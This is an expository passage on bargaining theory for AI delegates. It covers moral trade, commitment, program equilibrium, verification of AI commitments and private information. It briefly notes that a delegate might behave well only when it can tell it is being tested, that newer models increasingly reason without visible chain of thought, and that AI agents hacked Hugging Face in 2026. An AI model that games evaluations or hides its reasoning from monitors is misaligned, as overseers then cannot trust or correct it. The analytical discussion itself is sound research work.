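The result for different beliefs makes the demanding assumption that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities can't disagree if their current probabilities are common knowledge. So a lasting disagreement between rational principals requires different starting probabilities. Critch notes that if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she has a reason to revise her beliefs, or to give up some of her weight in return for his information. Before accepting a bet, a delegate should ask why the other side is willing to take it.

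Even when the principals agree about a fact, a joint system shouldn't always adopt their view. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines an urn with many black balls and only a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. Someone then asks each person whether the number of white balls drawn is probably even or odd. Suppose both have drawn white. Each assumes that the other drew black, so both answer "odd". But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is even. The joint system therefore needs the delegates' evidence as well as their conclusions.

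Mongin's main target is spurious unanimity, which is agreement that rests on contradictory reasons. In one example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Half of them expect the bridge to end the country's traditional way of life, and welcome that. The other half treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge, because the reasons behind it cancel out. The bet on the power station has the same structure, since the principals agree on it only because they disagree both about who should get the capacity and about whether the station will open on time.

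*Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. If the government and the company each believed they had an 80% chance of winning, each would expect 80 − 15 = 65 from a fight. These add up to 130, so no division of 100 units would satisfy both. Both would prefer to fight, even though their expected total would be only 70 under any single estimate of the odds.

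One might want the joint system to have a single set of beliefs and a single utility function, and to respect every preference the principals share. Mongin describes a theorem showing that, at least under some technical conditions, when the principals differ in both beliefs and values, either no such system exists or it adopts one principal's beliefs or values. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) attributes similar results, for people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, to spurious unanimity. Mongin reports that most writers would rather give up the shared preferences than the consistent beliefs. Desai and colleagues make the opposite choice, since their system judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs.

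A model meant to predict a contract should include the bets, because loyal delegates will make them if they can. But anyone judging whether the contract is good should evaluate it with a single set of probabilities. If the principals dislike risk, the contract may well look worse than an even split. For example, a neutral observer who thinks red and green are equally likely expects Alice and Bob to get 15 each from their bet, compared with 20 each from half a cake.

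Mongin also applies the objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both support the bridge. This is very similar to trading issues, in which each principal accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants more. Here the objection seems too strong, at least for bargaining. When the government decides about inspections and the company decides about the schedule, both get what they expected, and no later discovery will show that one of them was wrong to agree.

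### Moral trade

Principals may also differ about what is right. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. For example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Both think the deal makes the world better, for the same reason that the trade between inspections and the schedule gave each principal 80.

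Moral trades are harder to check than purchases. Victoria has to trust that Paul stops eating meat. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have stopped anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Receipts and deposits can help with the first problem, but no contract can establish what Paul would have done without the deal. In a model, this is uncertainty about the disagreement point, and it gives Paul a reason to hide any plans to give up meat.

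Moral trade may become more important if views drift further apart. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that people with superintelligent advisers might still reach different moral conclusions, because they would start from different views and reflect in different ways. They suspect much of today's agreement is about things that are useful for almost any goal, such as health. With much better technology, someone who wants to maximize pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, while someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences might find little of value in it. If only a narrow range of futures is close to the best possible, they think partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to reach one, though only under the right conditions.

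Two sides with such differences can still trade if each merely finds the other's ideal worthless, because they can divide the available resources and each pursue its own ideal. But if each thinks the other's ideal is actively bad, every gain for one is a loss for the other, so they cannot trade.

Even then, they may have something else in common. Ord imagines that Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. The deal can work even if each believes their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the original plan as equivalent to giving $500 to their own side, so the deal is worthwhile if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. In 2012 a website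 called Repledge was set up to match Republican and Democratic donations in this way, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

If two principals disagree about everything, they have nothing to trade, but a deal can still save them what they would lose in a fight, as in the original two-delegate case. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) makes a similar argument about groups with different values.

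Absolute values cause a different problem. If the government would refuse even slightly weaker inspections, whatever it got in return, an ordinary utility function can't represent its preference, so Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies. The modeller can instead remove every policy with weaker inspections and let the delegates bargain over the rest. The original trade is still available, because it lets the government decide about inspections.

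Ord likewise thinks that moral rules about one's own conduct allow plenty of trade. For example, a vegetarian who believes that eating meat is forbidden can't agree to eat it, but can still pay someone else to stop. Strict rules can even help, because a party that considers it wrong to break promises is easier to trust. But if the company refuses inspections just as absolutely, no joint policy is acceptable to both, and the delegates return to dividing the 100 units.

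## Which promises and threats can be made binding

Several of the deals described so far require a party to do something later that it will not want to do when the time comes. The loser of the bet on the power station has to hand over the capacity instead of fighting for it, and a delegate that threatens a destructive fight has to carry out the threat. A commitment is a restriction on a party's own later actions that others can rely on. Changing which commitments are possible can change a model's prediction from a deal to a fight.

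### Credibility

Suppose A makes one final offer, and B can either accept it or fight. B announces that it will fight unless the company gets 50 units. If A believes this, its best reply is to offer 50, since the government would expect only 45 from a fight. B's strategy is also a best reply, because B never has to carry out the threat. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

But if A offers 26 anyway, B can get 26 by accepting or 25 by fighting, so it accepts despite its earlier threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out B's threat because it requires best replies from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. We can find this equilibrium by working backwards: B accepts anything above 25, so A offers barely more than that, and the deal is about 75/25.

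The same test applies to promises. If A promises to pay B next month for a favour today, B should ask what A will gain next month by paying.

The version of Clifton's agenda published by the Effective Altruism Foundation describes three ways in which a threat can still be credible. A party that meets the same opponents repeatedly can build a reputation by carrying out its threats. People often refuse insultingly small offers even though refusing costs them money, and an AI system with a human in the loop may do the same. A party can also remove its option to back down, or make backing down worse for itself. Modellers usually have this last method in mind when they assume that a party can commit.

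### Four assumptions about commitment

The table applies four assumptions to the arms race between North and South and to the division of the 100 units. Where both sides have equal powers of commitment and a deal is possible, it assumes they split the surplus equally.

| What the delegates can make binding | Arms race (North, South) | Capacity (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2, −2 | 60, 40 if the units change hands at once |
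| One side's own conduct (North's or A's) | −2, −2 | almost 75, 25 |
| A joint contract | −1, −1 | 60, 40 at once or in instalments |
| Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments | −1, −1 | 60, 40, though other splits are also equilibria |

If only A can commit, it can bind itself to refuse anything below 74, and B will settle for 26. If both can commit, each has a reason to do so first. In the arms race, commitment doesn't help North if it can commit only to holding back, because South would then build and North would get −3. Commitment would help if North could see South's choice before making its own. North could then commit to copying South, and South would hold back to get −1 instead of −2.

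A joint contract needs somebody to enforce it, such as a court. With conditional commitments, each side binds itself separately, but what it must do depends on what the other has committed to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that ordinary contracts also have this structure, since each party is committed to honouring the contract only if the other is. The paper also gives the example of a shop promising to match any competitor's price. If all the sellers in a market make this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the others, so each does best to charge the monopoly price. This is efficient for the sellers but bad for their customers.

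### When power is about to shift

Commitment matters most when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose the capacity yields 100 units per period for ten periods, or 1,000 in total. Each side still loses 15 units in a fight, but the fight permanently decides who controls the capacity. B's chance of winning is 0.4 now but will be 0.1 from the next period on, perhaps because the government is about to deploy a much better AI system. Both sides know all of this, and both value future units as much as present ones.

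1. If B fights now, the company expects 0.4 × 1,000 − 15 = 385.
2. If B waits, the most that A can give it in this period is all 100 units.
3. In the next period, 900 units will remain, and A will be able to get 0.9 × 900 − 15 = 795 by fighting. It will not accept less, so B can rely on at most 900 − 795 = 105.
4. B can therefore count on no more than 100 + 105 = 205 if it waits, so it fights.

The government expects 0.6 × 1,000 − 15 = 585 from the fight, so the two sides lose 30 in total. Both would prefer a deal that gave the company 40 units in every period, because the company would get 400 and the government 600. But after the first period, A could get 795 by fighting and only 540 by keeping the deal. Better information would not help, since B fights because it can predict that A would break the deal.

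Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down in this way if the amount that one side can secure by fighting rises from one period to the next by more than the surplus. Here A's amount rises by 210, from 585 to 795, and the surplus is 30. The difference, 180, equals B's shortfall of 385 − 205.

A binding long-term contract removes the reason to fight if it gives the company between 385 and 415 in total. Only A, which acts for the government, has to be bound. Once B is weak, it can expect 0.1 × 900 − 15 = 75 from a fight, so it would rather keep the deal. The government gains from binding itself, because a contract that gives the company 400 leaves the government with 600 instead of 585.

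The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If B's chance fell by only 0.05 per period, it would still reach 0.1 after six periods, but A could avoid a fight without a contract. A would give B 85 units in the first period, 75 in the second, 65 in the third and so on, each just enough to make B willing to wait another period. Even a single sudden drop would not cause a fight if it left B with a chance of at least 0.3.

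AI capabilities can jump suddenly, and AI systems may speed up their own development. Goldstein therefore proposes capping improvements in capabilities to make war between humanity and AI systems less likely. The same reasoning applies to two governments whose strength depends on their AI systems, but the cap would itself be an agreement that both governments have to keep.

Powell shows that the same condition explains two other causes of war. One is an advantage to attacking first. In the single-period example, suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.2. A can then expect 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65 from attacking first, and B can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45. These total 110, so no division of 100 units keeps both from attacking. Choosing to talk shifts power to the other side, because it gives that side the chance to attack first.

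The other cause is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power, as computing capacity may be. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which concessions do not lead to war as long as each changes the odds of winning only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that changes the odds sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass that confers a military advantage. If 70 units of computing capacity were enough to train a system that would win any fight, and 69 were not, B could not safely concede the 70th.

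Peace can also be too expensive to maintain. If each side has to spend 2 units per period on deterring an attack, ten periods of peace cost 40 in total, more than the 30 lost in a fight that settles the matter. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. In such a case the sides need a binding agreement to disarm as well as one about the division.

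### Programs that read each other

When no court can enforce a contract, delegates might still bind themselves through their own code. In a program game, each principal submits a computer program that chooses its move, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The idea dates from the 1980s, but Tennenholtz named it in *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

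Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma is a strict version of the conditional instruction suggested earlier for the arms race. It holds back if the other program's entire text is identical to its own, and builds otherwise.

1. If both governments submit this program, the texts match, both sides hold back and each gets −1.
2. If South submits anything else, the texts differ and North builds. The best South can then get is −2.
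3. Neither side gains by switching, so the two programs are an equilibrium.

This is a one-off game with no court and no reputations. North's threat to build is credible because North has already submitted its program and can't reconsider. Building wouldn't hurt North in this game, but submitting a program also makes threats credible when carrying them out would hurt the side that made them.

The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. In episode 49 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld notes that an extra space breaks the match, as does rewording the rule to "if the programs are different, build; otherwise, hold back", which means the same thing. This might not matter if the two governments can agree on a text beforehand. But programs written by different people at different times would almost certainly not match, so both would build.

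Checking an opponent's code for a friendly phrase is worse than requiring a full match, because a program can include the phrase and still defect. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and he thinks the winner contained those words and defected.

### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) describes one called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other side will hold back. If it finds one, it holds back too. Otherwise, it builds.

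Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each has to prove something about a program that is waiting to prove something about it. In fact they cooperate, thanks to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains how this applies to FairBot:

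1. Let the statement be "both FairBots hold back".
2. If the statement has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and hold back, which makes the statement true.
3. The formal system can verify step 2 by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Both FairBots find it and hold back.

As long as the formal system proves only true facts about programs, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it never holds back against an opponent that builds. It also holds back against a program that always holds back, although FairBot's principal would do better if it built.

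The original FairBot may search forever for a proof. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch gives a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough, but according to Levine, how high it must be is still an open problem. If the limit is too low, they find no proof and both build. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked proofs of this kind by computer.

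The practical obstacle is that today's AI delegates are large neural networks, and it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what they will do.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also simulate its opponent instead of reasoning about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would act against it and takes the same action.

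If both sides use this program, North's program simulates South's, which may simulate North's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of holding back without running another simulation, so the chain ends after about 20 programs on average. The last one holds back and all the others copy it, so both sides hold back every time.

If South submits a program that always builds, North's program builds 95% of the time and holds back 5% of the time, so South averages 0.95 × (−2) + 0.05 × 0 = −1.9, which is worse than the −1 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares North's program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, though North's program simulates the previous round instead of playing it.

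*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that two such programs still cooperate in equilibrium even if they use different probabilities. Programs that compare texts would fail to cooperate because of that difference. Simulation also works on a neural network that nobody understands, if the other side can run it.

With three parties, however, each program has to simulate two others, and the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds they simulate, so their chains of simulations end together. Without shared randomness, simulation can't support every outcome that text comparison can.

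Oesterheld says researchers still lack a formal definition of robustness. For example, it isn't obvious how harshly a program should treat an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

### Many equilibria

In the arms race, program equilibrium turns mutual building into mutual restraint. It is much less informative about how parties will divide something. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibrium: an outcome can occur if and only if some combination of the parties' strategies produces it and each party gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

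The proof uses a longer version of the program that compares texts. Each copy contains the agreed outcome and a list of punishments, one for each party. If the texts match, everyone plays their part in the outcome. If one party submits a different text, the others carry out the punishment listed for that party.

In the two-delegate case, the worst either side can do to the other is fight, so the government can always secure 45 units and the company 25. Every split that gives the government between 45 and 75 units is therefore a program equilibrium, and so is the fight itself. If each side can also fight destructively, at the costs given earlier, the government can secure only 35 and the company only 10. The range of possible splits then widens to between 35 and 90 units for the government. New ways to make threats binding leave the modeller with more possible outcomes to choose from.

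The theorem permits all these outcomes without selecting one. Two governments that want to submit matching programs first have to agree on the split to write into them, and they will disagree about this just as they disagreed about the split itself. A modeller still needs a bargaining solution, or some account of how the parties came to choose their programs. (Programs can do more than the ones described here. For instance, they can disclose private information on condition that the other side does too, as Di Giovanni and Clifton propose, or renegotiate if their demands clash.)

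### Verifying an AI system's commitment

All these results assume that each side can read the program the other will actually use. How close is this to being possible?

An AI delegate's written instructions are the easiest part of it to inspect. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could model language models if we treat the prompts as the programs and the models as interpreters. Governments or companies could let the other side audit these prompts. But B would have to know that A is using the prompt it has shown, and that the model will follow it, which current models don't do reliably. An audit would also reveal the government's minimum if the prompt mentions it.

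If both sides have access to the same model, B can run A's prompt and see how A behaves. This is close to the simulation approach and is probably its most practical form today. The test fails if A can distinguish it from the real negotiation and behaves well only when tested.

Trusted hardware can help show that the prompt and the model are the real ones. Chips already on sale can sign a statement of exactly which software they have loaded, and the other side can check the signature. But the signature only identifies the software, so B may learn which neural network A is using and still be unable to predict its decisions. A government that owns the chip may also find a way to tamper with it.

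Both principals could instead hand their delegates to a third party that runs them on its own server. Similarly, one computer runs all the programs in Tennenholtz's model. The operator can confirm which instructions each delegate has without revealing them to the other side. Anthropic was in roughly this position in *Project Deal*, where Claude bargained for every employee. Companies may find an operator they all trust, but two hostile governments probably won't.

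Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal structure. If it succeeded, B could check A's intentions directly, but in 2026 it is far from that goal. Levine writes that even the engineers who design a model often can't follow its thinking except by reading its chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning. When AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on such text to learn how the agents had planned the attack. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. A commitment that B can check today may therefore be harder to check in the next generation of models.

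Even perfect knowledge of a program may not be enough to make its promises credible. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but a robot's code may output "cooperate" while its hand presses the button for "defect". The foundation's agenda suggests that cryptographic proofs about physical facts might one day solve this problem.

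A government can break a commitment more simply by replacing its delegate. In the example with ten periods, suppose A's code gives the company 40 units in every period, and B has verified this. After the first period, the government can still switch A off and fight. The commitment is binding only if the government has given up the power to do that, for instance by letting an outside operator control the capacity. Even then, the operator's machines must be somewhere the stronger side can't seize them. Giving up this power is also risky for the government, since it could no longer correct a delegate that was making a mistake.

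More transparency isn't always safer. Clifton observes that close monitoring may let a country discover another's doomsday device before it is finished. But a threat has an effect only if the other side can see it, so transparency also gives countries a reason to build such devices.

A modeller can reasonably assume binding contracts for delegates that trade on a marketplace, where the operator controls the payments and is itself subject to the courts. For two governments, it is better to start by assuming that neither can commit to anything, and to add a binding promise or threat only after identifying what would stop the government from going back on it.

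## What the delegates do not know about each other

So far, each delegate has known what the other side would get from a fight. In practice, a company knows better than a government how well its own business would survive one. Suppose a fight would reduce the company's payoff by 15 units, as before, or by only 5 if the company has quietly built backup sites. Only B knows which figure is correct. The company still expects 25 from a fight if the reduction is 15, but it expects 35 if the reduction is 5.

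### Types and beliefs

A party's type is everything relevant that it knows and the other side doesn't. Here B has two possible types, high-cost (15) and low-cost (5). The modeller also has to specify A's beliefs, the probabilities A assigns to each type. Most models assume a common prior, meaning the parties all start from the same probabilities and then each learns its own type.

A party's strategy now consists of one plan for each type it might be. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type of each party has chosen its best plan, given the other parties' plans and the probabilities of their types. Modellers usually use a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires that no party relies on threats it wouldn't carry out and that every party updates its beliefs when it observes something new.

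### Better terms or less risk

Suppose A makes one final offer, which B either accepts or answers with a fight. High-cost B accepts 25 or more, and low-cost B accepts 35 or more. No other offers are worth considering, because 30, for example, costs A more than 25 and still doesn't satisfy low-cost B. If low-cost B has a probability of 0.2, A faces this choice:

| A offers | High-cost B (probability 0.8) | Low-cost B (probability 0.2) | A's average |
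|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | accepts, A gets 75 | fights, A gets 45 | 69 |
| 35 | accepts, A gets 65 | accepts, A gets 65 | 65 |

The government does better on average with the low offer, so a loyal delegate makes it and takes a 20% risk of a fight. *The Causes of War*, the outline of a university lecture, calls this the risk-return trade-off. On average, the government gains 4 units from the gamble and the company loses 8. The difference of 4 units is the expected waste from a 20% chance of a fight that destroys 20.

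B can't prevent this by announcing that its costs are low. A high-cost B would say the same thing, because it would get 35 instead of 25 if A believed the announcement.

Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains A 10 units if B's costs are high and loses A 20 if they are low. The safe offer is therefore better if the probability that B's costs are low is more than one third. An early version of *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives a formula of the same form for a country that hides its military strength. The threshold is the difference between the two types' minimums, divided by that difference plus the total cost of a war.

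A's best offer depends on whether B's secret is its costs or its strength. Suppose both sides' costs are known to be 15, but only B knows whether its chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.5. B's minimum is again either 25 or 35, but a strong B also lowers what A can expect from a fight, from 45 to 35. If A offers 25 instead of 35, it now risks losing 30 to gain 10, so it prefers the safe offer of 35 once the probability that B is strong exceeds one quarter.

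A fight is less likely when B's possible costs are closer together. If low-cost B's cost were 10 instead of 5, its minimum would be 30. A would then get 70 units from the safe offer, one more than from the gamble, so it would make the safe offer and avoid a fight. Manea and Maskin (2020) describe a similar effect in a sale. A seller who faces a buyer worth either $3 or $7, with equal probability, does best to charge $7 and lose half the sales. If the higher value falls to $5, the seller does best to charge $3 and always sells. The expected total gain rises from $3.50 to $4, even though the buyer values the good less on average.

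The calculation assumes that A's offer is final. If B expected A to offer 35 after a refusal, high-cost B would have a reason to refuse 25 as well, and A would learn less about B's costs from a refusal. Anyone who uses the final-offer model should therefore explain what stops A from making another offer.

Even if the model is right, it predicts only how often fights occur. *War Is in the Error Term* compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A single fight or peaceful settlement between A and B would be consistent with the model, so we would need many similar negotiations to test it. There is some early evidence that training can produce hard bargainers of this kind. Di Giovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which an AI agent trained by reinforcement learning reached agreement with humans less often than one trained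 to imitate people.

### When no procedure is efficient

In the example above, a platform could prevent every fight by imposing a 60/40 split, because both types of B prefer 40 to fighting. But in some negotiations, no rule works for every type. The best-known proof of this concerns a seller and a buyer.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, assume that:

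- One seller has one indivisible object, and one buyer may pay money for it.
- Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the probabilities for the other's value.
- The two values are independent. Each can lie anywhere in some range, with no gaps, and the two ranges overlap.
- Neither party minds risk, and each values money in the same way whether or not they have the object.
- Each can refuse to take part if they expect to lose by it.
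- Nobody outside the negotiation subsidises it.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The theorem covers every procedure, including ones nobody has invented yet, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a coordinator could ask both parties for their values in confidence, work out what they would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, which equilibrium rules out. We therefore only need to check procedures in which both parties report their values honestly.

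Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. The proof then works as follows:

1. If a buyer's value rises by $1, the buyer can still report the old value and get the object just as often, with an extra dollar of benefit each time. To keep reports honest, the buyer's expected gain must rise by $1 times the probability of getting the object.
2. In an efficient procedure, a buyer with a value of $60 gets the object with probability 0.6, a buyer with a value of $30 with probability 0.3, and so on. Adding up these increases from $0 gives the buyer an average gain of at least $16.67.
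3. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain at least $16.67 on average.
4. Efficient trade creates only $16.67 on average, but the parties need $33.33 between them. Someone else would have to pay the other $16.67.

Without a subsidy, the parties have to give up some profitable trades. In a procedure that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of what the object is worth to them plus $25, and the buyer bids two-thirds of what it is worth to them plus $8.33. If the object is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer bids $48.33. They don't trade, although both would have gained at $50.

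In this equilibrium, the parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, a quarter of the range. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure does better on average. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that it achieves average gains of 9/64 of the range out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. They compare it with a fixed price of $50, which the parties can only accept or refuse, and which achieves 75% without either party having to guess anything about the other. A marketplace for AI delegates might reasonably accept the lower figure for the sake of simplicity.

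Faster or cleverer delegates can't avoid the inefficiency, since the theorem already assumes that both parties bargain perfectly. But the result depends on which values are possible. If the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, with equal probabilities, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. A modeller who allows only two values for each party may therefore miss an inefficiency that appears as soon as values in between are possible.

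Who owns the assets also affects how hard it is to get both parties to participate. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) studies parties that trade several assets. If each already owns some of the same asset, getting both to participate can be easier, because the hardest party to persuade may no longer be one with an extreme value. If each owns a different asset, each is both a seller and a buyer, and participation is harder to secure again. This difficulty can disappear if the assets are worth much more together, as when one side has the chips and the other has the electricity.

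### Proving facts about oneself

The theorem assumes that the parties can make claims but can't prove them. AI delegates might be able to prove some of theirs, for example by showing code, test results or records that the other side can check.

If B can easily prove its cost, A can learn from B's silence. Suppose the cost could be 5, 10 or 15. If it is 5, B would want to prove it. A would then assume that a silent B has a cost of 10 or 15, so B would also want to prove a cost of 10. A can therefore infer from silence that the cost is 15. Economists call this unravelling, and it can reveal all the private information even when disclosure is voluntary.

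In the two-type example, proof would end the fighting. A would offer 35 to a company that proved its low costs and 25 to one that stayed silent. The table compares average results with and without proof, for two different beliefs:

| Probability of low-cost B | Without proof (A, B) | With proof (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69, 27 (20% risk of a fight) | 73, 27 |
| 0.4 | 65, 35 | 71, 29 |

The government gets all the benefit, because it still makes the final offer. If low-cost B has a probability of 0.4, the company is worse off when it can prove its costs. Without proof, A makes the safe offer of 35 to both types of B. With proof, high-cost B loses 10, and low-cost B gains nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines situations like this, where a fully informed opponent would push the discloser down to the least it would accept. It finds that, in some equilibria, a party that can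 disclose evidence may do worse than if it couldn't. A modeller shouldn't assume that better verification helps both principals.

Unravelling can also fail if disclosure takes substantial resources, or if A does not know whether B has any proof to offer and so can infer less from B's silence. Di Giovanni and Clifton focus instead on cases where evidence that would help B in the negotiation may also expose B to attack.

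Suppose B can prove its costs only by letting A's inspectors into its two data centres, one of which is vulnerable to sabotage. If A sabotaged the vulnerable one, the government would gain 5 and the company would lose 10. If A sabotaged the other, the government would lose 10. Without an inspection, A doesn't know which is vulnerable. Guessing would lose the government 2.5 on average, so A leaves both alone. After an inspection, A would know which one to sabotage. A low-cost B would then get an offer of 35 but lose 10 to sabotage, leaving it with 25, so it would rather refuse the inspection and fight for an expected 35. A therefore learns nothing, makes the low offer, and takes the 20% risk as before.

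If B could prove its costs without revealing the weak point, this problem would disappear. That may be difficult for AI systems, because a neural network's knowledge isn't neatly divided into parts that its owner can show separately. Sharing the network to prove one fact may expose many others.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

B would open its data centres if A first committed not to exploit what it learned. But A can't choose suitable terms until it knows B's costs, so each delegate is waiting for the other. Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this with a device that can read the other side's device. Like the programs in the previous section, it determines what its owner will do, but it also determines whether to disclose its owner's private information.

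In the two-delegate case, the devices could work like this:

1. A's device promises to give B 26 units if its costs are high and 37 if they are low, and not to attack the weak point.
2. B's device discloses its costs and the weak point only if A's device contains that promise.
3. If both devices match the agreed pair, B discloses and A keeps its promise.
4. If either party submits a different device, the other discloses nothing to it and fights.

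The government now gets 0.8 × 74 + 0.2 × 63 = 71.8 on average, compared with 69 from the gamble. High-cost B gets 26 instead of 25, and low-cost B gets 37 instead of 35. Everyone gains because there is no fight. Without proof of B's costs, this arrangement would fail, because high-cost B would claim low costs and collect 37.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's folk theorem generalises this example. With these devices, an outcome is possible in equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold:

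- The parties can bring it about by some combination of actions, which may depend on their types and on a shared random signal.
- Each type of each party expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and kept their own secrets from it.

A theorem by Françoise Forges for devices that can't disclose information has a third condition, incentive compatibility, which means that no type gains by pretending to be another. Verified disclosure removes this condition, so efficient outcomes become possible even where Myerson and Satterthwaite rule them out. The early version of the paper compares what different kinds of disclosure make possible. The table assumes that the delegates can already make conditional commitments and that the outcome gives every type enough to satisfy the second condition:

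| What a party can prove | Disclosure with conditions | Disclosure without conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything or nothing | any efficient outcome | those outcomes, if everything unravels or nobody gains by lying |
| Selected facts | any efficient outcome | those outcomes, if everything unravels or nobody gains by lying about what is still secret |

Conditional disclosure can help even when neither side has a weak point to protect. Suppose two firms lobby for a contract. Each knows only its own value for it, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The firm that spends more wins, and neither gets its money back. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm with a value of 80 spends 32. It wins 80% of the time, so its expected gain is 0.8 × 80 − 32 = 32. With conditional disclosure, both can reveal their values and agree that the firm with the lower value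 will spend nothing, so the other wins by spending almost nothing. A firm with a value of 80 still wins 80% of the time, but its expected gain is now nearly 64.

Devices that look for an exact match are fragile, as the previous section explained. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt Oesterheld's simulating program, so that it both discloses and cooperates if the others would do the same. The small chance that it does so unconditionally makes it slightly exploitable. If that chance is 1% and the highest possible payoff is 100, a cheat can gain at most about 2 units on average.

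If a delegate's code contains the secret, the other side learns it before any condition has been checked. One solution is to keep the secret in a separate module. Another is for each delegate to put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices have decided. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes everything inside. Human envoys can't use this method, because nobody can erase what they have learned.

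The box only provides security and doesn't judge the deal, so Di Giovanni and Clifton say the arrangement needs no mediator. Both sides must still trust whoever built the box. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system has the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and that systems from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments. Like the folk theorem for programs, the result does not determine the terms of the deal. The devices could just as well give the company 30 and 40 as 26 and 37.

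### When a party cannot measure its own strength

So far, we have assumed that B knows its own costs. If the fight depended on an untested AI system, the company might not know whether it would lose 15 or 5, so B couldn't prove which figure was right.

This can make a fight less likely. If both delegates think there is a 20% chance that B's cost is 5, B's expected cost is 13 and the least it will accept is 27. A offers 27, B accepts, and the government gets 73. A gambled in the original example because B knew more than A did, but here they are equally ignorant.

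Now suppose that B privately runs a test that gives the right answer 75% of the time, whichever cost is the true one. A good result raises B's minimum only to about 29.3, and a bad one lowers it to about 25.8. A's best offer is now 29.3, which B accepts after either result. The test is so unreliable that a lower offer would save A too little to justify the risk of refusal, provided both delegates know how unreliable it is.

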